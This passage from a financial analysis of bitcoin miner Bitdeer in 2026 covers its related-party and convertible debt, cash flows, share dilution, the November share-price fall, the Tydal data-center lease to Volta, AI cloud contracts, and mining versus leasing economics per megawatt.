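| Others, including holders of convertible notes | $0.03 billion | $1.18 billion |
| Total | $0.52 billion | $1.32 billion |

A related party is a person or company with close ties to the borrower. The $491 million due to Bitdeer's related party within a year was more than twice Bitdeer's cash at the end of September, though Bitdeer may have repaid some of it by then. In the first half of 2026, it borrowed about $527 million from the related party, in cash and bitcoin, and repaid about $391 million. The two sides seem to renew the loans regularly, so Bitdeer can probably manage the deadline as long as the lender is willing to keep renewing them.

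Some of this debt is owed in bitcoin, so its dollar value falls when the price of bitcoin falls. Bitdeer recorded a $24 million gain for that reason in the first half, but the gain gave it no cash to spend on construction. Bitdeer also hands over bitcoin as security for the loans, and it recorded a $16 million loss on bitcoin that the related party owed to it.

Convertible notes are loans that the lender may exchange for shares at a set price, normally above the market price on the day the notes are sold. Companies like them because the interest is usually lower than on ordinary debt and they don't have to repay the notes in cash if the share price rises enough. Bitdeer's shares were near their lowest price ever in late November, so holders of its existing notes had little reason to convert. Unless the shares recover, Bitdeer will have to repay the notes or replace them with new debt.

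Bitdeer paid or accrued $32 million of interest in the second quarter, or about $130 million a year at that rate. The annual figure is more than 60% of the net operating income Bitdeer expects from Tydal in the first full year, and the Tydal loan would add more interest.

The cash flows for the first half of 2026 show where Bitdeer's money came from. The figures below are rounded.

| First half of 2026 | Effect on cash |
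|---|---|
| Running the business | −$505 million |
| Selling bitcoin | +$402 million |
| Buying property, machines and other equipment | −$360 million |
| Selling new shares, after costs | +$485 million |
| New convertible notes, after retiring old ones and buying a related option | +$237 million |
| Related-party loans in cash, after repayments | +$61 million |
| Other items | −$1 million |
| Increase in cash | +$318 million |

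The first two lines are best read together because a miner pays for electricity in dollars but earns bitcoin, and Bitdeer's accounts treat the sale of that bitcoin as an investing item. In the first half, even after selling bitcoin, Bitdeer was about $103 million short before it bought any equipment. Investors and lenders therefore paid for all of its new equipment and construction, and for part of its running costs.

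Bitdeer could not keep that up for long without another large share sale. It also has almost no bitcoin left to sell beyond what it mines each week. It held 1,502 bitcoin in June 2025 and 150 a year later. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Sells 265.5 Bitcoin as Weekly Mining Output Declines* (2026) reports that by late October it held none of its own, after selling all 265.5 bitcoin it mined that week. At $60,000 each, they would have brought in about $16 million.

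### Paying for AI cloud chips

Bitdeer also needs chips for its own AI cloud business, and they cost far more than the building that houses them. Volta borrowed roughly $103,000 per GPU. At that rate, filling the two further halls at Tydal would cost about $1.3 billion.

Bitdeer expects to take over the data center in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, in the first quarter of 2027 and plans to install 128 Nvidia systems there. At an illustrative price of $4 million each, the systems would cost about $510 million. Bitdeer would need that money at almost the same time as it finished the second phase at Tydal.

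Bitdeer's plans go well beyond these two sites. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Posts $320.7 Million in Third-Quarter Revenue as Net Loss Widens* (2026) reports that Bitdeer has secured about 332 IT megawatts for its AI cloud. Equipping all of it at Volta's cost per megawatt would take about $10 billion. Bitdeer would not need all the money at once, and could reduce the amount by leasing chips or using cheaper ones. It could also borrow against customers' contracts, as Volta did.

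Bitdeer estimates its AI cloud backlog, the revenue still to come from signed commitments, at $2.9 billion. It warns that this revenue depends on power reaching the data centers and on GPUs being in place. Customers will pay much of the backlog only after Bitdeer has installed the GPUs, so that money can't help buy them. Any money left over from the Tydal loan would help pay for the GPUs, which is probably why Bitdeer wants to borrow more than it needs for the building.

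### Share sales in 2026

Bitdeer issued no shares or warrants as part of the lease, but it sold shares to fund the company as a whole. It raised $492 million before costs in the first half of 2026, nearly all of it in the second quarter. It used an at-the-market program, in which a company gradually sells new shares on the stock exchange at the current market price.

Bitdeer does not match each dollar raised to a particular project, but more than half of its investment in the same quarter went into bitcoin mining while it was presenting itself to investors as an AI infrastructure company. It spent $266 million on equipment and construction, including $150 million on making its own mining machines. The other $116 million covered data center construction, GPUs, and tariffs and freight for mining machines.

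The number of shares grew as follows:

| Date | Class A shares | All shares |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 191.2 million | 235.6 million |
| 30 June 2026 | 227.4 million | 271.8 million |
| 30 September 2026 | 231.8 million | 276.2 million |

Class A shares are the ones that trade on Nasdaq. The last column adds 44.4 million class V shares and assumes that their number did not change after June. Someone who owned 1% of Bitdeer at the end of 2025 and bought nothing more would have owned about 0.85% nine months later, and their claim on Tydal's profit would have shrunk in proportion. The new shareholders paid cash for their shares, so whether the earlier shareholders gain or lose depends on what Bitdeer earns with that money.

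Within a week of announcing the lease, Bitdeer was planning to sell more equity. It cannot have sold many of those shares by the end of September, because its class A share count rose by only 4.4 million in the third quarter. Selling 4.4 million shares at the late August price of about $9.63 would have raised a little over $40 million, and Bitdeer may have given some of them to staff instead.

### The share price from June to November

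Bitdeer's shares fell by roughly 7% on 29 June, when the company announced the conditional lease without naming the tenant or the price, as The Block's *Bitdeer stock pops and drops on $4.7 billion AI data center lease* (2026) reports. They closed at $11.37 on 3 August, according to FinancialContent's stock quote page. The next morning, with the terms public, they rose 23% before the market opened, but by mid-morning the gain had shrunk to 8%, at $12.24.

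Mark Palmer, an analyst at Benchmark Equity Research, drew investors' attention that day to the main weakness of the headline figure, which is Volta's right to leave after ten years.

The shares had lost that gain by around 20 August, when InTickers' *Bitdeer Technologies Group (BTDR) Stock Analysis* gives a price of $9.63, 15% below the close the day before the announcement. They were down almost 14% during trading on 14 October, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Bitdeer Technologies Group (A) Aktie unter Verkaufsdruck* (2026).

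The shares fell the most in November. They traded at about $2.93 on the morning of 27 November, down 61.5% in a month, according to CoinLab's *Tether buys $10M more Bitdeer shares, stake now 17.9%* (2026), which cites The Block. That implies a price of about $7.60 in late October. Bitdeer's market value, counting both classes of shares, was about $3.1 billion just before the lease announcement and about $0.8 billion on 27 November.

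### The November fall

Bitdeer published its third-quarter results on 10 November, the month its shares fell. It lost $0.46 a share, more than the $0.34 analysts had expected, but its revenue was well above their estimates, according to 24/7 Wall St. The results also showed that its cash was shrinking quickly. The loss or the shrinking cash could have led investors to sell, but the timing alone doesn't show that either did, and CoinLab's report gives no reason for the fall.

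The wider market also fell, but Bitdeer's shares fell about five times as far. Insider Monkey's *Bitdeer (BTDR) Has a $2.9 Billion AI Cloud Backlog*, citing Reuters, reports that the S&P 500 index of large American companies had fallen 11.6% from its October peak by 20 November.

Bitcoin also fell by much less than Bitdeer's shares. Dividing Bitdeer's mining revenue by the bitcoin it mined gives an average price of about $72,000 in the third quarter. CoinLab listed bitcoin at about $59,700 in late November, 17% lower. A fall of that size hurts a miner more than someone who just holds bitcoin, because the miner's electricity bill stays the same. At the third quarter's output, it would cut Bitdeer's quarterly revenue by about $47 million, more than four times its gross profit for that quarter.

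Bitdeer's debt magnified its shareholders' losses. In late October, its shares were worth about $2.1 billion and its debts, on the June figures, were $1.8 billion, so investors valued the business at about $3.9 billion before subtracting debt. A month later, the same total was about $2.7 billion, a drop of about a third. The debts had not shrunk, so shareholders bore the loss and their shares fell by more than 60%.

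A fall of a third is still much larger than the market's or bitcoin's, so something more specific to Bitdeer, or to companies like it, probably contributed. The ten-year termination right probably doesn't explain the fall, since analysts were already discussing it in August. Bitdeer also hadn't dropped the lease, which it still listed among its highlights on 10 November.

At a discount rate of 10%, the NOI from the first ten years of the Tydal lease is worth about $1.4 billion, or $0.9 billion after the remaining building cost, which is more than the $0.8 billion market value of Bitdeer's shares. But shareholders receive only what is left after Bitdeer has paid its lenders, and they also have to fund the mining business and the AI cloud. The low share price can therefore reflect doubts about those obligations even if investors expect Volta to pay.

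### Tether's purchase and the cost of new shares

Tether, the company behind the largest dollar-linked digital currency, bought 3.72 million Bitdeer shares on 25 November for about $10 million, an average of $2.69 each. CoinLab reports that Tether now owns 41.45 million class A shares, or 17.9% of the class and about 15% of all Bitdeer shares. Its stake was 19.7% in an earlier filing, and fell because Bitdeer issued new shares faster than Tether bought them.

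Tether gave no reason for the purchase in its filing. It may see the shares as cheap, but $10 million is small compared with its existing paper losses. The 37.7 million shares it held before the purchase fell in value from about $430 million on 3 August to about $110 million on 27 November.

Tether bought existing shares on the open market, so its money went to the sellers and did not help pay for Tydal. Bitdeer receives cash only when it issues new shares. At $2.69 a share, raising another $492 million would take about 183 million new shares, equal to almost 80% of the class A shares now in existence. Raising that amount in the first half of the year took fewer than 40 million shares, at an average price of roughly $13.

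That leaves the Tydal loan as the most obvious source of money for the remaining work. Bitdeer could also spend less on mining machines, sell part of the Tydal campus, which it still owns in full, or delay some of its AI cloud sites. Delaying Volta's halls would make little sense because they are the part of the AI business that already has a tenant committed to paying rent.

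## How far Bitdeer has moved from bitcoin mining to AI

Bitdeer is still mainly a bitcoin miner. In the third quarter of 2026, 86% of its revenue came from mining for its own account and about 6% from its AI cloud. Tydal contributed nothing because Volta owes no rent until the halls open. Once both phases are running, the lease would supply about 15% of revenue at current levels but most of the gross profit. A megawatt leased to Volta should earn Bitdeer about six times as much gross profit as a megawatt used for mining.

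### Revenue by business

In August, The Block's *Bitcoin miner Bitdeer's shares sink 15% despite revenue growth* (2026) described the company as "expanding beyond its core bitcoin mining business". That fits Bitdeer's plans better than its accounts:

| Revenue | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-mining | $59.3 million | $168.4 million | $217.5 million |
| Co-mining | – | $25.0 million | $59.9 million |
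| AI cloud | $1.3 million | $14.0 million | $20.4 million |
| Machine sales, hosting and other | $95.0 million | $21.4 million | $22.9 million |
| Total | $155.6 million | $228.8 million | $320.7 million |

Bitdeer mines for its own account both at its own sites (self-mining) and at other companies' sites (co-mining). Together, these made up 38% of revenue in the second quarter of 2025, and 83%, 85% and 86% in the first three quarters of 2026. Bitdeer therefore came to depend more on mining during the year in which it signed its first AI lease.

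Bitdeer's AI cloud revenue was $1.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, EconoTimes reports, and about 11 times that a year later. But between the second and third quarters of 2026 it rose by $6.4 million, while own-account mining revenue rose by $84 million.

The biggest change since mid-2025 is that Bitdeer now keeps nearly all the mining machines it makes. In the second quarter of 2025, it sold $69.5 million of machines and accessories, more than it earned from mining. A year later, it sold $0.4 million.

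Bitdeer's sites were just as heavily committed to mining. Of the 1,752 megawatts that Bitdeer listed as online at the end of July, only the 2 megawatts at Cyberjaya, Malaysia, were running as an AI data center. Another 279 megawatts, including all of Tydal, were at sites that Bitdeer was converting or redesigning for AI. The rest was still for mining.

### Why more bitcoin brought a larger loss

Bitdeer mined 3,855 bitcoin in the third quarter, 248% more than a year earlier, but its gross profit (revenue minus direct costs) fell from $39.7 million to $10.8 million. Its gross margin fell from 23.4% to 3.4%, and its net loss widened from $30.1 million to $125.5 million.

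Bitdeer mined more bitcoin because it ran more machines. Average self-mining speed rose 173.5% to 79.6 exahashes a second, according to Jones, and co-mining supplied most of the remaining growth. For each exahash at its own sites, Bitdeer seems to have mined about 38 bitcoin in the quarter, almost exactly as many as a year earlier, so tougher competition does not explain the lower margin.

A lower bitcoin price explains part of it. Bitdeer earned about $105,000 for each bitcoin it mined in the second quarter of 2025 and about $72,000 in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Depreciation explains much of the rest. Bitdeer published enough detail for the second quarter to show where each $100 of self-mining revenue went:

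| For each $100 of self-mining revenue | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $56 | $50 |
| Depreciation and share-based pay | $20 | $47 |
| Other costs | $17 | $4 |
| Gross profit or loss | $7 | −$2 |

Electricity costs were a smaller share of revenue in 2026, even though bitcoin's price was about a third lower, because the new machines use less power per hash. But Bitdeer had to make thousands of them, so depreciation rose much faster than revenue. In November, Bitdeer also blamed its lower margin on higher electricity and depreciation costs, and said co-mining had added staffing and hosting expenses.

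By contrast, adjusted EBITDA, a profit measure that leaves out interest, tax, depreciation and several other items, rose from $25.5 million to $69.6 million in the third quarter. This measure is useful for judging whether the machines Bitdeer already owns are worth running. But it is a poor guide to whether they were worth buying, because it leaves out their purchase cost, and mining machines lose their value within a few years.

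About $136 million of other costs and losses turned the gross profit of $10.8 million into a net loss of $125.5 million. The largest such items in the second quarter were research, sales and administration, at $72.6 million, and net interest, at $31.1 million. Changes in market prices can raise or lower the result. For example, a $13.0 million gain on Bitdeer's Norwegian power contracts reduced the second-quarter loss.

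### Mining machines and co-mining

On the August results call, Basit called colocation an additional pillar of Bitdeer's business, alongside AI cloud, bitcoin mining, and the design and manufacture of mining chips. Colocation has one tenant and no revenue yet. The chip business earns revenue only when Bitdeer sells machines to outsiders, which it has almost stopped doing. Bitdeer also hosts other people's machines and rents out computing power for mining, but these older services are now small.

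Bitdeer still benefits from designing its own machines because they use less power. The industry measures this in joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy a machine needs for a trillion tries. Bitdeer's average fell from 25.7 J/TH in June 2025 to 15.8 a year later, so each megawatt now does about 63% more hashing. But development is expensive, and the company as a whole spent $36.1 million on research and development in the second quarter, partly because of a one-off expense.

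Bitdeer had $252 million of inventory at the end of 2025, mostly wafers, chips and machines. By June 2026 it had none, because it had reclassified that inventory as equipment for its own use. It then needed somewhere to run the machines, while it was taking mining capacity out of Tydal and planning to do the same at other sites.

Co-mining helps solve this problem. Bitdeer supplies the machines, and a partner supplies the building and power in return for fees or part of the proceeds. Bitdeer can start as soon as the partner has room, without building a site or waiting for a grid connection. If it later converts one of its own mines for AI, it can keep mining elsewhere.

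Bitdeer had 18,000 mining machines at partners' sites at the end of March 2026 and 56,000 at the end of June. The June machines had a combined speed of 15.9 exahashes a second and, at the company's average efficiency, would draw about 250 megawatts, more than the whole Tydal campus. Bitdeer had therefore replaced Tydal's mining capacity within months of removing it. Some of the Tydal machines may have gone to partners, but those machines were water-cooled and would need sites with suitable pipes and pumps.

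Mining at a partner's site, or co-mining, is less profitable than self-mining. In the second quarter, co-mining lost $3.9 million before overheads on revenue of $25.0 million, a gross loss of 16%, compared with 2% for self-mining. Other costs, which include hosting fees, were 12% of co-mining revenue and 4% of self-mining revenue. Co-mining lets Bitdeer use machines it has already made, but at second-quarter prices it did not cover their depreciation.

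### A megawatt of mining and a megawatt of rent

Mining and leasing both use power, so the income per megawatt shows which makes better use of a site. Bitdeer doesn't publish this figure for mining, but its speed and efficiency give the power its machines need. An exahash is a million terahashes and a megawatt is a million watts, so the millions cancel out:

power in megawatts = speed in exahashes per second × efficiency in joules per terahash

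In the second quarter, Bitdeer's self-mining speed averaged 69.5 exahashes a second. If these machines matched the company's average efficiency, they would need:

69.5 × 15.8 ≈ 1,100 megawatts

The table annualizes the quarter's self-mining revenue and costs by multiplying them by four, then divides them by that power. It compares the result with the first full year of rent at Tydal, using Bitdeer's estimate that running costs will equal about 10% of the rent. Both columns include only the power that reaches the machines.

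| Per megawatt, per year | Self-mining | Tydal lease |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $613,000 | $1,917,000 |
| Electricity | −$309,000 | Volta pays |
| Other running costs | −$24,000 | −$192,000 |
| Left before equipment, overheads, interest and tax | $281,000 | $1,726,000 |

The lease brings in about three times as much as mining before electricity costs. After electricity and other running costs, Bitdeer would have about $209 million a year from Volta across 121 megawatts, about six times the $34 million it would have from mining.

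The mining figures depend on how much the machines run. At the average of $44 per megawatt-hour, one megawatt of machines running nonstop would use $385,000 of electricity a year. The $309,000 in the table suggests the machines drew only about 80% of their full power on average. Bitdeer may have switched some off when electricity was expensive, and others may have been waiting for repair.

Mining income is also less stable than rent. Bitdeer paid an average of $52 per megawatt-hour for electricity in the first quarter. A return to that price would reduce the $281,000 a year that each megawatt of mining leaves by about $56,000, or a fifth. If bitcoin fell to its late-November price of about $59,700, the $281,000 would drop to about $178,000. Neither change would affect Volta's rent.

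The lease requires a much more expensive building than mining does, and as of August Bitdeer still had to spend about $4.1 million per IT megawatt on it. The lease would leave Bitdeer with about $1.45 million more per megawatt each year than mining, enough to repay that spending in just under three years, before interest. If the whole conversion had cost $1.2 billion, as in the most expensive earlier example, repayment would take about seven years, which is still within the ten years for which Volta must pay.

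A high enough bitcoin price would reverse the comparison. The answer depends on which costs are included:

| Costs included | Bitcoin price at which mining would match the lease |
|---|---|
| Running costs only | About $240,000 |
| Running costs and the remaining building cost | About $160,000 |
| Running costs, the remaining building cost and depreciation of mining machines | About $200,000 |

The second and third rows assume that Bitdeer pays for the building over ten years at 10% interest, which comes to about $670,000 a year per megawatt. The third row is the fairest comparison for a company choosing between two long-term uses of a site, because mining machines wear out too. Its figure is more than three times the late-November price.

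Even $200,000 is probably too low. All three prices assume that each machine keeps earning the same number of bitcoin, but a higher price would encourage other miners to add machines, which would shrink Bitdeer's share of the new coins. The bitcoin software also halves the number of new coins per batch about every four years, and the next cut is due in 2028. Unless many miners then switched off their machines, the price needed to match the lease would roughly double. Volta's rent would also rise by 3% a year.

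These figures also help settle a disagreement about what mining is worth while a site waits for conversion. Potter told investors that mining keeps Bitdeer's power assets "productive and secured". Sandmark questioned the word "productive", given the second quarter's numbers. Self-mining left about $77 million that quarter after electricity and other running costs, so Bitdeer was right to keep running machines it already had. But depreciation and share-based pay exceeded that amount, which supports Sandmark's criticism where Bitdeer is making new machines to fill a site.

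### The AI cloud contracts

Bitdeer's other AI business is much smaller today, but the company has larger plans for it. At the end of September it had 4,328 GPUs installed, with 95% in use, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer’s AI Cloud Backlog Reaches $2.9 Billion as GPU Run Rate Holds* (2026). Current orders were worth about $86 million a year, the same as in August. That is roughly $20,000 per GPU, or $2.30 for every hour of the year.

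The $2.9 billion backlog equals 34 years of revenue at that rate, so most of it must come from GPUs Bitdeer has not yet installed. Bitdeer first announced the figure on 29 September, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer’s September Bitcoin Output Rises 200% From Year Earlier* (2026), and repeated it in October and November. The backlog does not include the $4.7 billion from Volta.

The largest known part of this expansion is in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. Bitdeer has sold the computing capacity there in two halves, for more than $800 million in total. It plans to install 128 Nvidia GB300 NVL72 systems, containing 9,216 GPUs, in the 21.7 megawatts of IT capacity it leases there, so the contracts are worth about $87,000 per GPU.

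Most of that money would go to costs, because Bitdeer has to supply the chips. If they cost the $510 million estimated earlier, $290 million of the contract revenue would be left. Five years of rent at Tydal's first-year rate would take more than $200 million of that, and Bitdeer would also have to pay for electricity, staff and interest. It may pay less for the chips or the space than these figures assume. But with so little left over, the profit could depend on what the GPUs earn after the first contracts end.

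The same difference appears at Tydal, where Bitdeer is the landlord. If all of Volta's reported contract with Anthropic relates to the site, Volta will receive about $13.8 million a year per IT megawatt, seven times what it pays Bitdeer in the first year. To earn that revenue, Volta has borrowed about $31 million per megawatt for GPUs, also about seven times what Bitdeer still had to spend on the building. An AI cloud provider collects far more revenue than a landlord, but it has to recover the cost of its GPUs before newer ones make them hard to rent out.

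Bitdeer's AI cloud has not made a gross profit in any quarter for which it has published detailed costs. In the second quarter of 2026 it had a gross loss of $2.3 million on revenue of $14.0 million, although nearly all its GPUs had been in use in March. Depreciation and share-based pay were $4.0 million of its costs. The other $12.3 million probably includes payments to outside suppliers, since Bitdeer mentioned higher "AI cloud service fee" costs and its 2 megawatts at Cyberjaya are too few for 4,328 GPUs. Moving to larger sites with its own GPUs could reduce those fees, but depreciation would take their place.

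Bitdeer says it has secured about 332 IT megawatts for the AI cloud, nearly three times what Volta is leasing. The sites reserved for AI cloud in the July site list came to only about 132 megawatts, or 179 with the two further halls at Tydal. Bitdeer must have found more space since then or decided to use part of a larger site, such as Rockdale in Texas.

Customers have probably not committed to most of the 332 megawatts. The Malaysian contracts bring in about $37 million per IT megawatt over their full terms. At a similar rate, $2.9 billion in contracts would cover about 80 megawatts, a quarter of the total. Shorter contracts would bring in less per megawatt, so the same amount would cover more capacity, but Bitdeer would have to find new customers sooner.

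Bitdeer warns against treating the backlog as a forecast. EconoTimes reports that the revenue depends on power and GPUs, and on customers meeting their commitments. The Johor Bahru handover is not due until early 2027, so even customers who intend to pay in full will not owe much for some time.

### What Tydal will add to the accounts

If both phases open on time, April to June 2027 will be the first full quarter of rent from all four halls. Bitdeer would then receive about $58 million a quarter from Volta, nearly three times what the AI cloud earned in the third quarter of 2026. The next table adds a year of rent to four times Bitdeer's third-quarter revenue and assumes that nothing else changes.

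| Business | Yearly revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-mining and co-mining | $1,110 million | 73% |
| Tydal lease | $232 million | 15% |
| AI cloud | $82 million | 5% |
| Machine sales, hosting and other | $92 million | 6% |

The two AI businesses would together supply about a fifth of revenue. If the Malaysian contracts last five years and bring in $160 million a year, their share would rise to about 28%. In late 2027, Bitdeer would still get most of its revenue from mining, unless it shut down much of its mining or the price of bitcoin collapsed.

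A lower bitcoin price can also make Bitdeer look more like an AI company, even if it adds no AI business. At $59,700 per bitcoin, mining revenue would be about $190 million a year lower and Tydal's share of revenue would rise to 17.5%. That share would also be larger in the first year if Bitdeer spread the reported rent evenly over the lease term or counted Volta's electricity payments as revenue.

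Tydal matters much more to profit. Depreciation of the remaining $500 million of building costs would reduce the lease's first-year net operating income from $209 million to between $159 million and $178 million. Bitdeer's gross profit, at its third-quarter rate, is $43 million a year. The lease would provide about 80% of the two combined, or somewhat less after depreciation of earlier spending at the site.

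At the late-November bitcoin price, the lease might do little more than offset losses elsewhere in the company. With the same machines, output and costs as in the third quarter, the rest of Bitdeer would make a gross loss of about $145 million a year. Bitdeer could limit the loss by switching off its least efficient machines, but depreciation would continue. It would still have to pay overheads and interest, which were about $100 million in the second quarter alone.

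### Core Scientific and the case for mining

Other miners have gone much further. Core Scientific, an American company, plans to stop mining bitcoin for its own account by 31 December 2026, the day Bitdeer hopes to open the first phase at Tydal. Core Scientific sold 3,374 bitcoin in the first nine months of the year and had 32 left, EconoTimes reports. Cipher Mining and Hut 8 have also leased large sites for AI.

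Core Scientific's accounts already show the change. It earned $215.4 million from colocation in the third quarter, nearly 60% more than in the quarter before, and was billing customers for 485 megawatts, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). Bitdeer earned almost the same amount from self-mining that quarter, $217.5 million, but its machines would need about 1,260 megawatts at full power, and it had to pay for the electricity. Some of Core Scientific's revenue may be reimbursement for electricity, which would narrow the gap, though probably not by much.

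That comparison is a strong argument for converting sites faster. It also suggests that Tydal's rent is realistic, since Core Scientific is collecting about $1.8 million a year per megawatt. Bitdeer has instead kept expanding its mining. In its September operating update, it reported a self-mining speed of 82.3 exahashes a second, up from 35.0 a year earlier.

Bitdeer has reasons to keep mining that don't apply to Core Scientific. It designs its own machines and has already paid for many of them. Quitting would waste much of that investment, and the machines would be hard to sell while other miners are quitting. Most of Bitdeer's sites also have no AI tenant, and it would earn nothing from leaving their power connections idle.

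Bitdeer may gain when competitors stop mining, because each remaining miner gets a larger share of the new coins. Bitdeer's own sites earned about 12% more bitcoin per exahash in the third quarter than in the second. The increase could be due to fewer competing machines or to Bitdeer's machines running for more hours.

These arguments support using the existing fleet more than enlarging it. Jones cites the research site OptimistFi, which argues that Bitdeer must turn its mining and hosting capacity into lasting gross profit before its spending on equipment overwhelms shareholders. Bitdeer had not yet done so. Its gross margin was 3.4% in a quarter when bitcoin averaged about $72,000, and bitcoin's price has fallen since.

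### Sites that could follow Tydal

Bitdeer says that some of its North American sites could follow the Tydal model. Potter told investors in August that there was "plenty of interest" in various sites, but Bitdeer has not announced another colocation lease. Bitdeer gave this account of the sites at the end of July:

| Site | Capacity (MW) | Planned use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockdale, Texas | 563, plus 179 planned | Colocation or AI cloud, perhaps with some mining | Mining while Bitdeer evaluates a conversion |
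| Clarington, Ohio | 570 | Colocation or mining | Power under contract, but no date because of a lawsuit |
| Weathersfield, Ohio | 300 | Colocation or AI cloud | Power expected in the last quarter of 2028 |
| Massillon, Ohio | 174, plus 47 planned | Mining | Mining, with two buildings under repair after a fire |
| Fox Creek, Alberta | 101 | Mining, with a design that also suits AI | Gas power plant under construction, due in the last quarter of 2027 |
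| Knoxville, Tennessee | 86 | AI cloud | Redesigned for larger customers, due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Wenatchee, Washington | 13 | AI cloud | Mine removed, design changing to suit newer GPUs, no date |

Tydal's main advantage was speed, and few of these sites can match it. Clarington and Weathersfield have no power yet. Knoxville and Wenatchee are further along, but Bitdeer now plans to use both for its own AI cloud, so it will need chips as well as buildings. Outside North America, Bitdeer's 600 megawatts in Bhutan, a third of its online capacity, are for mining only. Bitdeer is in the early stages of considering an AI cloud at Molde, its other Norwegian site.

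Rockdale is the closest match. It already has 563 megawatts, more than four times the gross power behind the Volta lease, and Bitdeer is mining there while it decides what to build. Cooling would be harder in Texas than in Tydal. At an illustrative PUE of 1.3, the site could supply about 430 IT megawatts. Leased at Tydal's first-year rate, that capacity would bring in roughly $830 million a year.

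Converting all of Rockdale would cost about $1.7 billion even at $4 million per IT megawatt, and $4.3 billion at $10 million. Bitdeer's market value in late November was about $0.8 billion, so the company would almost certainly need a tenant whose rent could support a large loan, and would probably convert the site in stages. It would also have to move or switch off machines using up to 563 megawatts, equal to more than 40% of the power its self-mining fleet needs. By the end of July, Bitdeer had not gone beyond what it called "active evaluation".
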